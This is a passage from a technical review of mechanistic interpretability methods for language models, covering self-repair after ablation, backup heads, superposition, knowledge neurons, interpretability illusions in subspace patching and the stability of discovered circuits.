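Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. Without the 2% rescaling, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

The size of this effect varies with the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) warns that zeroing can make a head look too important because it also deletes the head's average output. Zero ablation can therefore understate or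 overstate a head's importance. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it, or holding the rescaling factor fixed during the ablation.

### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary and John circuit to study how to find backup heads systematically. On their prompts, the intact model had an average logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

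To check that this rise was keeping the logit difference up, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* treats such a mismatch between joint and separate effects as the sign of redundancy.

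A circuit can leave out the backup heads and still look faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without backup heads or heads that work against the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads. The simpler circuit did much worse on this test when they removed whole classes of heads. But even the 26-head circuit failed for some sets of heads chosen to make the mismatch as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

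Conditional co-ablation looks for components that become important only after others have gone.

1. Choose a primary set of components, such as the three name movers.
2. Remove a candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the model's predictions change.
3. Remove the primary set, then remove the candidate as well, and measure the additional change.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

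A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is. Step 3 also captures interactions among several components without testing each combination separately. With three name movers, the difference in a candidate's effect on the logits includes its interactions with each of them, with each pair, and with all three together.

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. For example, suppose a model's output is A + B + C. On every test prompt, A writes 1, B writes 1 − A, and C writes 0 because it only responds to French. B and C both write 0 in the intact model, but if A is removed, B writes 1 and the output doesn't change.

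| Removed | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | – | 1 | – | 1 |

In the intact model, B and C both have an activation of 0, the output has the same gradient with respect to each, and removing either one changes nothing. Any score computed from these three quantities therefore ranks B and C equally. Conditional co-ablation can distinguish them because, once A is gone, removing B changes the output by 1 and removing C doesn't change it.

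The proof shows that such cases can exist, not that they are common. The real backups contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they weren't completely dormant. Scores from the intact model could be used to identify them somewhat better than chance. The best of these scores, attribution patching with GradDrop, had an AUROC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.941 for conditional co-ablation.

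The benchmark favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Simply measuring how much each head's direct effect changed after that removal gave an even higher AUROC of 0.971, although this requires knowing the right and wrong names. Two scores that used only the model without name movers reached only 0.758 and 0.767, so comparing the model with and without the name movers made a large difference.

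Which heads are in the primary set also matters. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With these sets, the AUROC fell to 0.40.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a set of primary components to start from. If self-repair hides these too, a search based on ablation alone may miss them. Measuring direct effects in the intact model is a better way to find the ones that write to the output.

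### Does ablation switch components on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which seem to compensate for a removed one are only doing what they always do. In one sense this is true of any network, because its weights determine how it responds to an intervention. Their more substantial claim is that the response is proportional to how much of a signal the researcher removes, with no threshold at which a component switches on.

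They showed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false versions of the same statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these core neurons' activations in steps from the value for one version to the value for the other. The position on this scale is the dose:

dose = 2 × (m − v) / d

where v is the value given to the neuron, m is the midpoint between its two natural values, and d is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the one shown. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about which version the model was shown, and −1 swaps in the opposite value.

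Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4.

| Value given to the neuron | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation goes further than a complete swap on the true statement, and on the false statement it doubles the signal that the researcher meant to delete. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. Its dose is about 0 on average if the data are balanced, but it can be large when a neuron's two natural values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues calculated these doses for two name movers in GPT-2 small and found that the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6.

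They then measured how much later neurons and other weight-based directions contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They describe the relation with a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + slope × dose

For one neuron in Gemma on false statements, the fitted line predicts a contribution to the right verdict of −0.10 − 0.73 × dose. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the neuron works against the right verdict, with a predicted contribution of −0.83 (measured −0.72). The prediction is −0.10 at dose 0 and 0.63 at dose −1 (measured 0.61), where the neuron supports the right verdict. If an ablation brought the dose to 0, the predicted contribution would rise by 0.73, and this would count as self-repair even though the neuron had followed the same rule throughout.

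Of the 81 later directions, 68 had slopes that reliably differed from zero. Fifty-two of these had negative slopes and acted as counterweights, contributing more when the core's signal was weaker. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the core's signal on. These figures can't be generalized to all components, because the researchers chose directions associated with words for truth or falsity.

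The figure of 68 also counts every nonzero slope, whether or not the response is linear. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model, but a quadratic curve predicted the same points better. The response also levelled off beyond −1. A line is therefore a good approximation within the natural range, but it is not exact.

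They repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task by changing the signals of heads 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Copy suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Of the seven heads they list as backups, five responded linearly with much shallower slopes of −0.02 to −0.13, and two hardly responded.

These results conflict less with those of Gong and colleagues than the terms "dormant" backups and "standing" counterweights suggest. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. And a component can respond linearly yet be undetectable in the intact model. In the earlier example, B writes 1 − A, which is linear, but it writes 0 when A is intact. The proof about missed backups therefore holds even if every response is linear.

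The accounts would conflict over a component that stayed at zero until most of the signal was gone and then switched on. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a component.

### How much is only rescaling?

Estimates of how much the rescaling step contributes range from a few percent to about 30%, but they measure different things.

| Study | Intervention | Part attributed to rescaling |
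|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Removal of three name movers | About 20% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping the signal of core neurons | At most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution |

Rushing and Nanda call their 30% figure a rough indication. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, so 30% is 0.15 (half of the self-repair) by the first description and 0.09 by the second.

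The 4.5% ceiling comes from three neurons, one in each of three models, and covers only how much rescaling changed each neuron's own contribution. It leaves out the amplification of the rest of the logit, which accounts for most of the repair in Rushing and Nanda's formula. The interventions also differ, since deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value deletes nothing and sometimes made the stream larger. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not apply to deletions. The result supports their claim that the later neurons really changed their contributions, but it doesn't contradict the 30% estimate for ordinary ablation.

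### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether self-repair changes with model size. They used six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary and John task. They split the result as follows:

drop in logit difference = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of rescaling

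Heads contribute different amounts, so to compare the models fairly, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from every model rather than the same number of heads. They then repeated the test while holding selected backup heads at their original outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Share repaired | Drop with backups held fixed |
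|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative drop means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation. The three smaller models repaired more than the whole loss, while the two largest repaired about a third. When the removed contribution was smaller, at 0.5, the 410M model repaired 0.55 and the 12B model repaired about 0.12.

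Much of the difference comes from suppression. Copy suppression heads lowered the intact logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression to release. This comparison used two suppression heads in every model, so it could miss suppression spread over more heads in the larger ones. Any missed suppression would change how much of the repair is attributed to suppression rather than to backups, but not the total repair.

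The backups were still active in the 12B model, since holding them fixed increased the drop by 0.30. Yet the combined direct contribution of all attention heads outside the ablated and suppression groups rose by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads changed in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the backups' response, but they haven't tested this.

Models of similar size can repair different shares of the loss. Pythia-6.9B repaired 32% in this test, but the 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% at middle layers. McGrath and colleagues, who studied the Chinchilla model, removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall, and either choice could explain the difference. The Pythia results also stop at 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much repair to expect in much larger models.

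### Interpreting an ablation that changes nothing

If ablating a component has no effect, the model can do without it on the prompts tested, given the replacement value used and with the other components' outputs able to change in response. This is useful to someone who wants to shrink the model by deleting the component, and it is evidence that deleting this component alone would not remove the behaviour. But it doesn't show that the component played no part in the intact model's answer.

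The ablation may also have failed to remove the signal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that in resample ablation, a replacement from a prompt with the same answer leaves the signal almost unchanged. Averaging over many replacements doesn't fully solve this, because replacements that leave the signal in place dilute the effect of those that remove it. A researcher should first check that the component's relevant output changed.

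If it did, further tests can help distinguish an irrelevant component from one whose loss the model repaired.

| Test | Expected if irrelevant | Expected if repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the component's direct effect in the intact model | About zero | Large, if the component writes to the output |
| Ablate it while holding suspected backups at their original outputs | Still no change | Performance falls |
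| Ablate it together with suspected backups | Same damage as removing the backups alone | More damage than the separate effects add up to |

None of these tests can prove that a component is irrelevant. Measuring direct effects misses a component that acts only through later ones, and the other two tests work only if the researcher has guessed the right backups. The joint ablation also needs a comparison with other sets of heads whose removal does similar damage by itself.

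Complete repair appears to be less common than partial repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is often tolerable in a search for circuits, because the researcher only needs to know whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides much of their effect. The risk of misclassifying a component is greater near the cut-off. Suppose two heads each have a direct effect of 0.5, and the model repairs 20% of the loss from removing one and 80% of the loss from removing the other. Their measured effects are then 0.4 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.2, the researcher would keep the first head and discard the second, even though their direct effects are equal.

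## What happens when one component serves several behaviours?

A component that takes part in many behaviours can look as if it belongs to only one of them. Removing it then also damages others that the researcher didn't test. Researchers often respond by changing the unit they study, for example from single neurons to directions that combine many neurons. This avoids some of the side effects, but a search over directions can also find a direction that controls a behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

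### Three features in two neurons

According to Zhang and colleagues, many neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others.

A small invented example has two neurons and three features: French text, program code and legal text. Their directions are 120 degrees apart.

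- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Law: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and treats a negative sum as zero. On French text, the two neurons have the values 1 and 0. The result is 1 for the French feature and −0.5, which becomes zero, for the code and law features. Code and legal text work the same way, so two neurons can represent three features as long as the features rarely occur together. A French legal text gives the neurons the values 0.5 and −0.87, and the result is then only 0.5 for both the French and law features.

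The table shows what happens to each feature's readout when we set a neuron to zero.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout, intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes French and reduces the code and law readouts by a quarter each. A researcher who studied only French would call neuron 1 the French neuron, and both a contrast localizer and an ablation would support that label. A researcher who studied only code would see a 25% drop and could call the same neuron a code neuron.

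Code has the opposite problem: it looks spread out because it changes both neurons, although a single direction captures it completely. Zeroing neuron 2 damages code more than zeroing neuron 1 does, but it damages law exactly as much as code.

Patching one neuron can even produce a feature that neither prompt contains. If we run the network on French text and give neuron 1 its value from code text, the activations become −0.5 and 0. The code and law features then both have a value of 0.25, although neither text involves law.

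In a real model, features overlap less but spread over more values. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 values per token. If a feature points in a random direction, zeroing one of these values removes about 0.13% of its readout on average, and zeroing a random 1% removes about 1%. Removing the feature's whole direction deletes it and reduces the readout of another random feature by only about 0.13%. Any method that tests values one at a time would therefore make a behaviour that depends on such a feature look spread out.

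### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to attribute facts to individual neurons is the knowledge neuron thesis, a 2022 proposal that two to five MLP neurons can account for a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search for neurons to grammar.

1. Collect many prompts that call for the same answer.
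2. Score each neuron with integrated gradients, as in EAP-IG, but raise that neuron's activation from zero to its natural value instead of blending two prompts.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts.
4. Raise or lower the 70% threshold in steps of 5 points until between two and five neurons remain.

A short list of neurons is no evidence that the model stores a fact compactly, because in the last step the researcher adjusts the threshold until the list is short. The final threshold is more informative, since it shows how consistently the same neurons score highly. In BERT, it ranged from 62% to 78% for six tests of agreement between nouns and words like "this" and "these", and from 52% to 81% for six kinds of fact. By this measure, grammar is about as localized as factual knowledge. The neurons for both were in the top layers.

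One neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those". When Niu and colleagues set it to zero, the probability of both words fell, as did that of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been part of the search. This is good evidence that the neuron is connected with plurals in general. But the probability of "scattered" also fell, and "scattered" is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting"), although more common with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not only a rule of grammar.

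Suppressing the neurons often changed probabilities without changing the model's answer. In the grammar test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three related tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

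The results count against the claim that a fact is stored in these neurons, because the model usually gives the same answer without them. They don't show that the neurons are unimportant, since accuracy is a coarse measure. Removing a neuron could halve the probability of the right answer without letting a wrong one overtake it, and self-repair could also have hidden part of the effect. Finding grammar neurons shows that a successful search can't establish whether a neuron stores knowledge or some other regularity in text. It is weaker evidence against the thesis than it may seem, since a sound method could find neurons for both facts and grammar.

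### Two kinds of head for one ability

Attention heads can also serve several behaviours. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as giving opposites after "hot: cold, tall: short". Researchers have attributed it to two kinds of head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

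Induction heads continue repeated patterns. When the current token has occurred before, they attend to the token that came after it last time. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for this behaviour by giving each model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how much each head attended to the correct token.

Function vector heads carry a summary of the task. To score a head, the researchers averaged its output over correct prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

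The top 2% of heads on the two scores barely overlapped. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. This is weak evidence in the smallest models, because 2% of heads is one head in Pythia-70M and about three in GPT-2 small. The scores were related, however. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

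When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, they harmed the models' ability to learn from examples more than when they removed random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did only about as much harm as removing random heads if they kept the top function vector heads. Removing function vector heads still did considerable harm when they kept the top induction heads. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction the effects of heads that serve as both induction heads and function vector heads.

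This control shows that heads specialized in induction are largely dispensable for these tasks. If a head contributes to both induction and function vectors, the control can't show which role matters, because ablating the head removes both. The comparison also favours function vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their causal effect on in-context learning but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. However, they used separate tasks to score and test the heads, which rules out the simplest form of circularity.

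The findings also depend on the measure of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which made the earlier case for induction heads, compared a model's prediction error early and late in a text. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

A measure of in-context learning can improve when a model gets worse, because it tracks only how much the error falls as context grows. Suppose the error is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a gain of 0.5. If an ablation raises the errors to 3.4 and 2.7, the gain rises to 0.7. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, and suggests that the damaged models had more left to gain from context.

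Some heads change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads in the Pythia models had high induction scores early in training, and that these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse. Learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function vector mechanism, or these heads may be polysemantic and still do both. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance a lot.

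### Changing the units

If neurons and heads have several jobs, a natural response is to look for units that have only one. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature's direction, and each a measures how active that feature is. In the French, code and law example, an ideal dictionary would represent the activation (−0.5, 0.87) as "code 1, French 0, law 0".

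The researcher can then remove French by setting its activity to zero. This changes nothing on code, where that activity is already zero. If the researcher instead removes everything along the French *direction*, this sets neuron 1 to zero and code loses a quarter of its readout, as before. Side effects therefore depend both on how the researcher removes a feature and on whether it is the right one.

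Dictionaries also have limitations. Their reconstructions are only approximate, so replacing an activation with one may already change the model's behaviour. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions differed from natural activations more than natural activations differed from one another. A trained dictionary also needs to outperform a random one before its features count as evidence. And a behaviour that depends on a single feature may still involve hundreds of neurons, so finding that a behaviour is compact in features doesn't show that a developer could change it by editing only a few weights.

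A second approach searches for a direction that controls one chosen variable. In the Mary and John task, the variable might be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Distributed alignment search trains a direction v so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the variable had changed. If v has length 1, the patch is

patched activation = old activation + (v·source − v·old) v

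where "source" is the activation on the other prompt. Only the part of the activation that lies along v changes. The researcher doesn't have to guess which neurons are involved, but the search rewards any direction that produces the right output, however it does so.

### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the resulting problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example is a three-neuron network that copies its input x to its output. The neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3.

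Neuron 3 carries the signal. Neuron 1 follows the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input.

We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5. The direction v points equally along neurons 1 and 2, so v = (0.71, 0.71, 0).

1. The old activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along v, these measure 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83. All of this comes from neuron 1.
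3. The patch adds 2.83 × v, or (2, 2, 0), so half of the change in neuron 1 is written and an equal amount goes to neuron 2.
4. The activation is now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what it would have been for x = 5, so the patch appears to have worked completely. But neuron 3, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value. The patch instead used the variation in a disconnected neuron to activate a dormant one.

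| What we patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neurons 1 and 2 in full has no effect, even though the direction v lies entirely within them. It is therefore a warning sign when patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none.

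Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction encoding name position both in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 values, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions do not affect the output. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model scores the right and wrong names equally on average, and a larger drop means it scores the wrong one higher.

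| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is approximated as whatever the three name mover heads can't use to decide where to attend. Without their disconnected parts, the stream direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of its own. All the tests used new names and sentence templates, so the MLP direction wasn't simply fitted to the training sentences.

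Alternatively, the MLP may really have two pathways for name position that normally cancel out, and the patch may disturb only one. Makelov and colleagues concede that their results don't rule this out. They consider it unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which can't contain a learned pathway. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

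### The published reply

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions reflect how a network actually represents information, and that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction.

They show this with the three-neuron network. The genuine direction is neuron 3, or (0, 0, 1). Part of it is disconnected, because raising neuron 3 by 2 while lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. This is just 20% of the original effect, so the test would classify the direction as an illusion.

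The same calculation leaves the suspicious direction with 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine one keeps. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales what remains to length 1. This restores the full effect of both directions, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the result worse. The toy network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction points the same way. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions, with or without rescaling.

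This objection is weaker for GPT-2's MLP, which can write in 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different connected parts. The contrast between the found direction and the whole MLP doesn't depend on the test.

Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in their reply. They regard 4.2% of answers flipped as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can halve when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the model in this experiment started out far more confident, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% brings the odds to roughly 6 to 1. The direction clearly affects the model, even though it rarely changes the answer on its own.

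In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues also point out, many directions could make a model return one particular answer, so this is poor evidence about how it recalls facts.

Wu and colleagues' own tests support searching beyond single components. No direction within a single head of layer 8 could flip the name position, but a direction in the combined output of the layer's attention heads did so in about 48% of cases. Wu and colleagues measured only flipped answers, so single heads may still have had smaller effects.

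Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the three-neuron network turns the suspicious direction into the genuine one. They call the MLP direction illusory because they treat an MLP layer as a meaningful boundary. The two sides differ less on what a patch can establish. A patch can show that a direction is enough to control the output, but showing that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs takes further evidence.

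### Testing with planted pathways

Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, later found that three common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. They call this shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They leave open how to tell the two apart.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this question by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had relied on them.

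In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through the planted pathway. For subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect these patches. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

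In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches from standard methods relied on later neurons leaving their natural range. This suggests that planted pathways exaggerate the risk in ordinary models. It doesn't contradict Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer. The check also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual.

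Liu and Chen ran a stricter search that excluded the direction found by standard alignment search and the main direction of variation in the activations. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this search's 154 successes on agreement were suspicious because they relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes relied on such neurons, which suggests that the model's real signal extends over several directions.

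Researchers can reduce the problem by penalizing directions that push later MLP layers into unnatural states. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the three more visible kinds of plant from over 98% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen also barred the search from the genuine directions, it still succeeded in 17% to 41% of cases, and at least 92% of those successes went through the plant. Even with the penalty, a search can therefore give a positive result where the model doesn't represent the variable.

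## Does the answer change with the data and the analyst's settings?

Researchers who repeat a search for a circuit often get a different one if they change the sample of prompts, the wording or the settings of the method. Some of this variation is noise in the estimates, and some occurs because a model can use different components for two wordings of the same task. It is less clear how much the variation matters, because two circuits with few connections in common may still carry out the same computation.

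### How small errors change a circuit

To compare two circuits, researchers usually compute their Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. If two circuits of 100 edges share 80, together they contain 120 different edges and their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. A difference in size also lowers the overlap, so a 10-edge circuit inside a 100-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1 with it.

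The coefficient of variation measures how much a score varies relative to its average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / |mean|

If an edge's effect averages 0.4 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, its coefficient is 0.5.

Many automated searches score every edge on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the edges above a cut-off. A small error in the averages can therefore change which edges are in the circuit. Suppose edges A and B have true averages of 1.00 and 0.98, both have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and there is room for only one of them. Over 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05 (the standard deviation divided by √100), which is only 5% but larger than the gap between the two edges. If the errors are independent, B will have the higher average in about 39% of samples. With a coefficient of variation of 1,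 the figure is about 44%. When many edges lie near the cut-off, the circuit can change a lot even though every average is fairly accurate.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation at each step. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement, and a "greater-than" task in which the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt.

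Exact patching of every edge takes a lot of compute, so they did it only in GPT-2 small, on the names and greater-than tasks. (They describe the experiment only for the names task but plot results for both.) The exact scores often had a standard deviation of about half their mean, so an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when it is measured exactly. The estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

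### New samples of the same data

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, on 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so their published averages cover different sets of tests. The last column below averages only the five combinations of model and task for which they report all three changes.

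| Change to the data | Average overlap, as published | Average overlap, same five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For the base Llama model on the names task, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap runs may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, so the overlap of 0.561 may overstate the effect of resampling alone.

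Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with every sample giving the same circuit. The next highest overlap was 0.69.

A better estimate can reduce some of this instability. EAP-IG multiplies the whole change in an activation by an average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, moving by 0.1 while the gradient is 10 and by 0.9 while the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 5 = 5, while the per-step method gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

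- Step by step, the effect is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
- EAP-IG gives 1 × (10 + 0) / 2 = 5.

Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and compared the resulting circuits across samples in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Overall, their method's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from EAP-IG, not the model.

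### The same task in other words

More data and better estimates won't help if the model uses different components for different wordings. To test this, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the names and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

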